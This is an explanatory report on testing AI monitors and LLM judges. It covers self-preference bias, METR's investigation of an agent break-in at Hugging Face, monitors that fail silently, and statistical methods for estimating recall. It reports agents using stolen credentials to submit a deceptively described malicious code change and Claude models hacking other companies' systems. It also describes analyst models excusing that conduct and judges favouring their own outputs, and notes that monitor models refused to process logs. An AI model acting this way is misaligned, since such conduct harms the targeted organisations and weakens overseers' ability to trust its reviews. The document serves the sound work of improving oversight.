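Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own output more highly than other judges do. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answers first because they are the best. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older open-weight models. Judged by how much they favoured their own family over the others, the Qwen models looked strongly biased (16 percentage points) and the Yi models not at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points. By this measure, all four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

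The order of the answers had a larger effect. The judge picked a different winner in 55% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the two answers. An operator worried about family bias should also check whether presentation order changes a judge's verdict.

More recent models show self-preference too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing the models' names. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges showed this bias, including those with some of the weakest answers. Revealing the names made the bias slightly smaller.

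*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), however, reran four well-known studies and argues that the bias they reported was largely uncertainty. A model tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it may be guessing when it later judges those answers. If it then picks its own wrong answer half the time, this looks like favouritism. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects lost statistical significance.

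That objection weakens the earlier studies but doesn't easily explain the medical result, because judges who guessed would on average place their own answers in the middle of the eight. A better alternative explanation is that the same beliefs shape both a model's answers and its judgments. If those beliefs include that a certain drug is the right treatment, the model will recommend it and then judge that recommendation to be correct. The effect on monitoring is the same as if the model favoured itself, because it approves its own mistakes.

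Most of these studies measure which of several answers a judge prefers, whereas a monitor has to decide whether a single run failed. *CAREBench* (2026) is closer to monitoring because its judges decided whether individual responses on child safety were acceptable. It found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards responses from their own model families, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses.

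The danger is clearest when a model reviews its own work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code changes and then rate whether they were correct, using tests to determine which ones were. When a model saw the change in a new conversation, its ratings separated working code from broken code with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model was asked for the rating in a follow-up message after writing the code, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Ratings of broken code rose the most. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and giving it more room to reason didn't help much either.

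The 0.99 is probably too good to expect elsewhere, because the code came from SWE-bench, an old public benchmark whose solutions the models may have seen in training. It is also far from the 53% in Cuadron and Gupta's test. The drop matters more than the starting point. Operators can largely avoid it by starting each review in a fresh conversation, but this costs more than asking a follow-up question, where the provider can reuse the text it has already processed.

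### METR's analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

All three conditions were hard to meet in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days, too little time to read the 1,300 or so transcripts themselves. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, including more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents under investigation had exchanged. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents often directed further agents, which directed others in turn.

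Most of the runs came from an unreleased OpenAI model, but METR estimates that about 5% of the agents involved were Sol, and the main set of transcripts included 122 of Sol's runs. Sol was therefore reviewing copies of itself as well as another OpenAI model. OpenAI provided the $400,000 of model use for free and raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The analysts produced well over a thousand pages of reports. METR found the reports hard to understand, and the analysts often failed to highlight the most important findings. The reports were also hard to check, because a line from a transcript or the message board made little sense without a lot of context, so the investigators had to take much of the analysis on trust.

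The investigators did find some errors. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An automated classifier was so poor at separating two kinds of message that METR merged them. The missing data was a silent failure, because a chart can look complete without it, and the analysts were supposed to find this kind of failure in others' work.

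The analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's account did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to look again, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the board". This was the message board where the agents were coordinating the attack.

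In *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (2026), Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved. The second opinion made the report worse. A vote between the two analysts would not have helped, because both relied on a record in which the agents treated one another's approval as permission. A list of the people who could authorise such an action might have prevented the mistake, although METR did not test this. Changing the analysts' instructions produced somewhat better results overall.

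This case can't establish whether the shared model was to blame. METR describes no comparison with analysts from another company, and a different model might have been just as easily swayed by the same transcripts. METR also could not rule out that Sol misled the investigators on purpose, though it noticed no instance of this. A useful test would be to give a few dozen of the same transcripts to several models and to people, and compare their accounts.

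Some of the findings are better supported because the investigators could check them against something other than the analysts' reports. They tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to transcripts, and concluded that their data covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. OpenAI supplied 20 exact times to test their method for reconstructing when events happened. Records can still be incomplete or altered, as some were in this case, so a monitor should compare them with independent sources where it can.

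METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. It also says that without AI, the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Both claims are plausible. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, they would total about a billion words, and one person would need more than 30 working years to read them.

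Albergotti concludes that using AI to keep AI in check fell short. That is fair if the standard is a report that needs no further checking. But the realistic alternative was three people reading a tiny fraction of the record, and they would probably have missed much of what happened. The lesson for an ordinary operator is to use AI analysts to find passages worth reading, and to have a person read the original before anyone acts on a serious claim.

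### Monitors that fail silently

A monitor can also fail without an error message. Hall and Thompson tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to process the logs. They suspect a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. METR had similar trouble at first, when OpenAI's filters for cybersecurity content interfered with its analysts. OpenAI gave METR access without the filters, which METR calls crucial but most customers can't count on.

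A refusal that would be easy to notice in a study may be recorded as a clean result in an automated pipeline. If the software searches the monitor's reply for findings and a refusal contains none, the run passes. Song's experiment had the same problem with failed calls. Fourteen calls to outside reviewers crashed, timed out or returned unreadable text, and the software scored each as a review that found no errors. Eight of them were in one group of 90 reviews, or about 9% of that group. Song discovered the mistaken scores only in a later audit.

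A monitor's refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across the runs it checks. A model that declines to discuss break-ins will decline most often when a transcript describes one, so the runs it leaves unchecked may be the ones that most need checking.

Falling back to another model when the usual monitor refuses or is overloaded ensures that runs still get verdicts, but those verdicts can be less accurate. Suppose the usual monitor catches 90% of failures and the backup catches 50%. If the backup handles 30% of the runs, overall recall falls to 78%, but nothing looks wrong because every run has a verdict. The log should therefore record which model answered. Song's records name only the model requested, and the same is probably true of many operators' records.

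A correct warning does not help if nobody receives it or acts on it. The judge in the coffee-ordering agent wrote notes about 125 conversations, but the quality gate did not use the notes. At OpenAI, staff received the June warning but let the tests continue. An alert needs a named recipient, a deadline, and a second person to notify if the first does not respond.

A heartbeat check can detect when a monitor has stopped completely. The monitor sends a short signal at regular intervals, say every five minutes, and a separate timer alerts a person if 15 minutes pass without one. Because the missing signal triggers the alert, this works even when the monitor has crashed. In Wu's system, where a monitoring script was down for seven days, such a timer could have alerted someone within minutes.

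But a heartbeat shows only that a program is running. The faulty virtual machines in Azure kept sending theirs, and a monitor that refused every transcript would do the same. Counting what happened to each run is more informative. If 10,000 runs finish in a day, the monitor's log should account for all of them. If it lists 8,900 passed, 300 flagged, 500 refused and 200 timed out, then 100 runs are unaccounted for and the monitor has judged only 92% of the total.

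A sudden change in the mix of verdicts is another warning sign. Awuni and colleagues dropped one model, Falcon 40B, partly because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its comparisons, while the other judges averaged 3.4%. A count of completed verdicts would not have revealed this problem. An operator can also send a known failure through the whole pipeline and check that the alert reaches a person.

Adding a second monitor to watch the first helps less than it seems, because their failures are correlated. Suppose each monitor is down 2% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. If half of each monitor's outages come from a shared cause, such as the same model provider, log feed or alert channel, both are down together about 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year. A third monitor with the same dependencies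 would barely reduce that time and would raise false alarms of its own.

The program that watches a monitor should be simpler than the monitor and share as little with it as possible. A timer and a count of runs need no language model, and they can send alerts through a separate channel. But the timer can stop too, and that is hard to catch without a person. One simple solution is to send a short daily message with the numbers of runs read, refused and flagged to someone whose job includes asking why when it doesn't arrive.

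## How to test whether a monitor is reliable

A heartbeat and a count of verdicts can show that a monitor is running, but not that its verdicts are right. To test the verdicts, an operator needs runs whose true outcome it knows from a source other than the monitor. Each of the five possible sources leaves a different gap, so an operator usually needs several.

| Source of truth | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
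|---|---|---|
| System state | Whether the final records match a known correct result | Whether the agent followed the procedure, or anything about tasks with no written correct result |
| Human labels | Whether a run met a request that takes judgement to assess | The answer where competent people disagree, or where the evidence lies outside what they read |
| Seeded faults | Whether the monitor catches a particular known fault | How often it catches natural failures |
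| Clean control runs | How often the monitor flags sound work of that kind | Recall, or the false-positive rate on messier work |
| Later-discovered failures | That the monitor missed a real failure, and often why | Recall, because nobody knows how many failures remain undiscovered |

A check of the system state is hard to dispute, but it covers only the end result. In 175 of the 300 faulty runs on Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the customer still got the right refund or transfer to a human. The agent had, for example, skipped an eligibility check that the customer would have passed, or added a false promise to its reply. A program that checked only the final state would label all 175 runs as sound. If a monitor caught the faults in these runs, scoring it against those labels would count its correct detections as false alarms.

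### People disagree about the right answer

People can judge things that no program can look up, such as whether a reply answered the question, but they often disagree. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from the early steps of a task, each acceptable on its own, that the task will end in an unethical action. In the study, at least two people judged each of 200 cases. Their agreement averaged about 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was lowest for cybersecurity (0.36) and highest for academic work (0.54).

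If half the cases are bad, an alpha of 0.47 means that two people disagree on about one case in four. If their mistakes are independent, each person is right about 84% of the time, so a perfect monitor scored against one person's labels would appear wrong on about 16% of cases. The researchers think much of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity, not just careless labelling. Reviewers of refunds should agree more often than this, because judging a finished run is easier than predicting an outcome from part of a record.

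Agreement can also look high just because failures are rare. In the coffee-ordering study by Zhang and colleagues, two people agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations they labelled, or 90%. But the first person found 15 defective conversations and the second found nine, and only eight of these were the same. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had caught a real defect that the other had missed. If a monitor flagged exactly the same 15 conversations as the first person, its precision would be only 53% against the second person's labels.

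Showing people the monitor's findings helps them notice more problems, but it also makes them more likely to agree with the monitor. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI scanners that read transcripts for signs of a faulty benchmark, such as broken tools or leaked answers. The reviewers could see the scanners' output when they labelled the 742 transcripts of the final test. This helped them confirm some problems that would have been difficult or impossible to find unaided, but they probably also accepted some claims that they would not have made themselves. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same weakness, because its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. An operator can get both an independent judgement and the benefit of the monitor's help by having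 a person label each run before and after seeing the monitor's finding, and recording both labels.

### Breaking things on purpose

A seeded fault is a known failure that someone places in the work to see whether the monitor reports it. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu made seeding a fault a rule for every new check in the personal-assistant system. Wu breaks whatever the check is supposed to protect, sees whether the alarm goes off, and then undoes the damage. Seeded faults exposed the 67 empty checks, which were empty because the program that ran them had been looking for their code in the wrong field of a configuration file. They also exposed checks that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

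Wu later staged 16 faults together, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu had added new checks in response to an earlier attempt. This is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure, since the checks in place when the first 15 real incidents happened could not have fully caught any of them.

An operator who measures recall with seeded faults also needs the clean run from which each faulty copy was made. Mohammadi calculates "paired discrimination" by subtracting the share of clean originals that a judge flags from the share of faulty copies it flags. A judge that can't tell the two apart scores about 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

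| Judge | Recall on seeded faults | False-positive rate on clean runs | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, reading only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, checking every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Anyone who compared these judges by recall alone would choose the one that flagged every clean run. The reply-only judge's 0.16 is lower than the 28-point difference between its two rates because the judge tended to flag the clean runs that gave rise to more faulty copies.

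Seeded faults can contain clues that natural failures lack. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply stated the right one, because the program had kept the original reply. A judge that read both could spot the mismatch. When Mohammadi used a language model instead, its reply matched the amount it had refunded in all 20 refund cases. Mohl and colleagues used seeded faults to develop their scanners because their natural transcripts contained few clear problems, but left them out of the final results. Operators should also leave seeded faults out when they estimate recall, although these faults are still the quickest way to find out whether an alarm works at all.

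Clean runs can be unrealistic too. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the agent to use its tools in a fixed order. The rule flagged none of the scripted clean runs, but it flagged 27 of 47 runs (57%) by a real agent in which the main rule checker had found nothing wrong. The false-positive rate on those runs would be slightly lower than 57% if some of them had faults that the checker missed. Real work with no known faults, like the unaltered papers in the audit of AI peer reviewers, is a better control, but somebody then has to investigate every finding.

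A reliable test also needs many clean runs. If a monitor flags none of *n* clean runs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.7/*n*, which is 3.6% for Mohammadi's 100 clean runs. If 5% of a fleet's runs failed, the step-checking judge's precision could therefore be between 55% and 100%. An operator who wants to rule out a false-positive rate above 0.5% needs more than 700 clean runs with no flags.

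### Failures that surface later

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents in which Claude models had hacked into other companies' systems. In September 2026 it disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The original review had relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts where the model had internet access. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* reports that Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

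Testing how well the reviewing model judged transcripts would not have revealed this, because the problem was in the choice of transcripts. Cases like this help find such gaps, but they are a poor basis for calculating recall. The first review found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, and that share would fall with every further discovery. The evidence also arrived seven months after the event. An operator should record every failure that a customer or colleague reports and check whether the monitor flagged it, but these reports omit failures that nobody noticed.

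### Why flagged runs alone can't give recall

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 runs and flags 600. Reviewers open all 600 and find 240 real failures, so precision is 40%. Recall also depends on how many failures are among the 9,400 runs that nobody opened. Recall is 96% if the monitor missed ten failures and 10% if it missed 2,160, but the 600 flagged runs would look the same in both cases.

The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged runs as well. If reviewers open 400 of the 9,400 unflagged runs and find four failures, about 1% of the unflagged runs are failures, which makes 94 in total. The estimate is then

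recall = 240 / (240 + 94) ≈ 72%.

Four failures are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of failures among the unflagged runs could plausibly be from 0.27% to 2.5%, or 26 to 239 missed failures. The table shows the resulting range for recall, along with two other results the sample might have produced.

| Unflagged runs reviewed | Failures found | Estimated recall | Plausible range (95%) |
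|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 72% | 50% to 90% |
| 400 | 0 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 1,600 | 16 | 72% | 61% to 82% |

Reviewers have to read about four times as many runs to halve the width of the range. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes how estimates from random samples are right on average but vary widely when defects are rare. It is more efficient to divide the runs into groups and sample more heavily from those where failures are more likely. Suppose 70 of the 94 missed failures are among the 1,400 unflagged runs with the highest suspicion scores. If reviewers read 200 of those and 200 of the other 8,000, the typical error in the estimated number of misses is 38, compared with 47 for a random sample of 400. A random sample would need about 600 runs to do as well.

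The operator has to calculate the failure rate separately for each group and multiply it by the group's size. Someone who pooled the 400 runs would find about 11 failures and wrongly conclude that the monitor had missed 250. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking other runs too, such as those that barely passed or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. This helps find failures, but it distorts the estimate unless the operator corrects for sampling those runs more heavily.

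Reviewers' mistakes also affect the result. They can miss failures more easily in unflagged runs, where no finding shows them where to look. If they recognise every failure in the flagged runs but only half of those in the unflagged runs, the monitor missed about 188 failures and its recall is 56%. Mistaking sound runs for failures can be just as damaging. If reviewers do this with 1% of sound runs, all four failures in the sample could be errors. A second person should therefore check each of those four, and reviewers should first read flagged and unflagged runs mixed together, without knowing which is which.

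A smaller sample is enough if the operator only wants to confirm that failures are not common. Mohl and colleagues calculate that finding no problems in about 75 transcripts can rule out a problem rate of 5% or more, if human reviewers notice 80% of problems. If 5% of transcripts did have problems, the chance of finding none would be (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^75, or just under 5%. A scanner that notices only half of problems would need about 120 transcripts. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% would take human reviewers roughly 750 transcripts.

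### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

Reviewing a sample every week is expensive, so an operator may want to estimate the failure rate from the flags alone in between. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges. It is the one that gave the true failure rate from an AI auditor's flags earlier:

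true failure rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

If a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 10% of runs, the true failure rate is (10% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 6.7%.

The formula divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, a difference called Youden's *J*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a small *J* makes the result unstable. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the result by 1.3 points when *J* is 75 points and by five points when *J* is 20. If *J* is zero, the monitor flags failed and sound runs equally often, and the formula gives no result.

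An operator has to estimate both error rates from labelled runs, and a small labelled set can leave the corrected share very uncertain even when *J* is large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether points made by different reviewers of a paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar ones. That is a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but the true rate could be as high as 9%. If the model called 10% of all pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8% at a false-positive rate of 3.2% and about 1% at a rate of 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals. They also had to assume that the model's error rates applied to pairs of human reviewers, which the labelled set did not contain.

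With fewer labels, the correction can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue of films, the researchers had labels for only three items that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a less obvious problem. An automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions, and the correction reduced it to 3.2. With 48 calibration examples for each condition, the interval around the corrected figure included zero, so the researchers could not say whether any difference remained.

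*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates, and proposes a way to divide the labelling effort to shorten it. The Rogan–Gladen estimate doesn't need a labelled set with the same mix of failures and sound runs as the fleet. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) deliberately changed that mix, the estimate stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the truth on average. The paper's own method, which uses the judge's full range of scores, was off by up to 14 points, although its intervals were about nine times narrower when the mix matched. With Rogan–Gladen, an operator with few failures can therefore add as many failed runs as it can find to the labelled set, provided they resemble the failures in the fleet.

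Zhang and colleagues apply the correction to the quality gate in the coffee-ordering agent, assuming that it flags 10% of conversations and has a recall of 18% to 22%. If the gate never flags a sound conversation, between 45% and 56% of conversations are defective. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the range is 29% to 38%. They conclude that such a gate would understate the problem by a factor of three to six, but present this as an illustration because they never measured the false-positive rate. If that rate were 10%, the gate would flag 10% of conversations even if none were defective. Their recall figure is also a share of recurring problems, whereas the flag rate is a share of conversations, and the formula needs the same unit for both.

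The correction formula failed on real data. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them, and with a flag rate of zero the formula can't give a defect rate above zero. A gate that flags often can be just as uninformative. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate flagged 121 (32%), every time because the agent had not responded. With a recall of 20% and no false alarms, the formula converts that 32% into a defect rate of 159%. The formula works only if the gate flags the kinds of failure that the operator wants to count.

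Even with good labels, the correction can't show whether the agent or the monitor got worse. In the example with 10,000 runs, the monitor had a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, and 3.3% of runs failed. If its flag rate rises from 6% to 8% the next month, the formula gives a failure rate of 6.3%. But the flag rate would also reach 8% if the failure rate stayed at 3.3% and the false-positive rate rose to 5.8%. The operator can tell which happened only by labelling some new runs.

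### MessageBoardAuditBench

Recall and false-positive rates suit a monitor that gives each run a verdict. An agent that investigates a pile of records and writes a report needs a different kind of test. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes an early attempt, *MessageBoardAuditBench*, from September 2026. The title plays on the word "slop-vestigation". Ryan Greenblatt used that word for METR's Hugging Face investigation, which he took part in, because it had relied on AI agents and they had made mistakes.

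The test uses a real incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents used a little-known German wiki as a message board. Researchers investigated the incident and published their report and the wiki's logs. The benchmark's creators removed the researchers' own notes from the logs, replaced 24 redacted names with invented ones, and restored some web requests that the report quoted but the logs lacked. A model receives the edited logs and must work out what happened and why. It has 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to write a report of up to 3,000 words, without web access.

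The creators drew 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that nobody could have discovered from the logs. Claude Fable 5.1 grades from 0 to 1 how fully a model's report covers each of the remaining 38. A formula then turns any grade of 0.5 or below into zero and rescales the rest, so that 0.75 becomes 0.5. Coverage makes up 70% of the final score, and the other 30% depends on how well the opening summary conveys the main story.

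| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with fallbacks to Opus 4.8 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% |

The top score combines the work of two models, because Opus 5 sometimes refused to continue and Opus 4.8 took over partway through two of the three 30-minute runs and all three two-hour runs. Fable 5.1 refused every request, so the creators excluded it as an investigator. With three runs per model at each time limit, the gaps between the leading models are too small to rank them. The 51.5% includes the mark for the opening summary, so it is not quite the share of findings that the model covered, although the post's own summary implies that it is.

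More time usually helped. Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. Astra did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes, and part of its problem was deciding what to include. When asked for a longer report of 5,000 words, Astra raised its coverage by six percentage points, the largest gain of any model tested.

The benchmark has no separate penalty for false claims. A model that reports 20 correct findings and ten invented ones gets the same coverage score as one that reports only the 20. The invented findings lower its score only if they use up space or spoil the summary. A true finding that the human investigators missed earns no credit. The benchmark therefore measures something like recall against the human report, and doesn't measure precision. Every model also receives logs from a real incident, with no incident-free logs as a control, so the test can't show whether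 a model would wrongly report a conspiracy in the records of an ordinary wiki.

The grader may be reasonably accurate, but the evidence is mixed. On one report, its grades were within 0.1 of the creators' for 26 of 30 findings. However, the creators had seen its grades first and adjusted them where they disagreed. The check on the summaries is more convincing because people graded 36 of them without seeing its grades. When they clearly preferred one of two summaries, the grader agreed 91% of the time.

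One of several objections readers raised in the comments was that the human report is at least 9,000 words long, three times what the models were allowed. The benchmark's creators replied that they had based the limit on a word count by an AI agent, which had stopped counting partway through the report. They noticed this silent failure only later.

A more serious objection was that the test measures reconstruction, not investigation. In the Hugging Face case, METR had to notice that its data were incomplete, ask for more and decide which records to trust. In the test, models start with a fixed set of files that other people have already found worth reading. The creators agree that they did not try to test those skills, and suspect that models are not very good at asking for missing information. Another reader wondered whether models would do better with narrow questions, such as whether a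 specific claim is true, and the creators think they probably would. If so, an operator could ask an agent to check particular claims rather than write an open-ended report.

A good way to test a monitor for a suspected bias is to change one detail and keep everything else the same. The creators did this to check whether loyalty to OpenAI might explain why its models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. When the creators changed the names and network addresses in the logs to make the agents seem to be Anthropic's, OpenAI's models were about as reluctant on average to suggest this. One reader suggested that Astra might still recognise its own style of writing, which the creators consider fairly unlikely.

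### A test protocol

The operator should settle the monitor's model, instructions and threshold before the final test, and should test on tasks that played no part in those choices. A monitor can do worse on unfamiliar tasks, as Advani's detector did when its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.83. Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners on one set of transcripts, then tested the unchanged scanners on another. Where a benchmark supplied transcripts for both sets, they used different tasks in each, and three benchmarks appeared only in the test. A shop could likewise develop its monitor on returns and exchanges and keep all address changes for the test.

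The operator should report results at the threshold the monitor will use in operation, with the underlying counts and an interval for each figure. For the monitor in the example above, the results are a 6% flag rate, 40% precision, a false-positive rate of about 3.7%, and a recall of 72% with a range of 50% to 90%. These intervals apply only to the monitor tested. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which compared eight monitors, warns that its intervals can't predict how another monitor would perform.

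That study also uses a stricter standard, under which a monitor catches a failure only if it flags the faulty run and names the step where the error occurred. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged 86% of the faulty runs but met this standard in only 72%. The stricter figure is the relevant one when someone will act on the finding without reading the whole transcript.

An operator should report recall separately for each type of failure, because a single figure can hide a type that the monitor usually misses. The same judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged but only nine of the 50 invented promises. If a shop's failures were split evenly between these two types, the judge's overall recall would be 59%. An operator can estimate overall recall for its own fleet by multiplying the recall for each type by that type's share of all failures and adding the results. The 18% recall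 for invented promises comes from only 50 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Rare but serious types therefore need extra examples.

Both the agent and the monitor can behave differently on a second attempt, so the operator should run the monitor several times on the same transcripts and count how often its verdict changes. Repeated runs don't replace new tasks, though. Five runs on each of 100 tasks give 500 results, but if results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* compares its conditions only on transcripts where a monitor gave a valid verdict each time, which is fair for comparing prompts. An operator should also include refusals and timeouts in the results, and count a miss whenever the agent failed and the monitor gave no verdict.

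The operator should repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or tools of either the agent or the monitor change. A new agent may fail in new ways, so the monitor's recall on the old agent's failures may no longer apply. Updates to the software that runs the monitor's model matter too. In August 2026, Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on their type. In October, with the same model and prompt but a newer version of that software, it flagged only 20% to 26%.

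Retests take little work with a fixed set of failed and sound runs. The operator should compare the old and new verdicts run by run, because similar totals can hide different misses. If the old monitor caught 80 of 100 failures and the new one catches 78, the new one may catch ten that the old one missed and miss 12 that the old one caught. If most of those 12 are phantom refunds, the shop needs to know before it switches.
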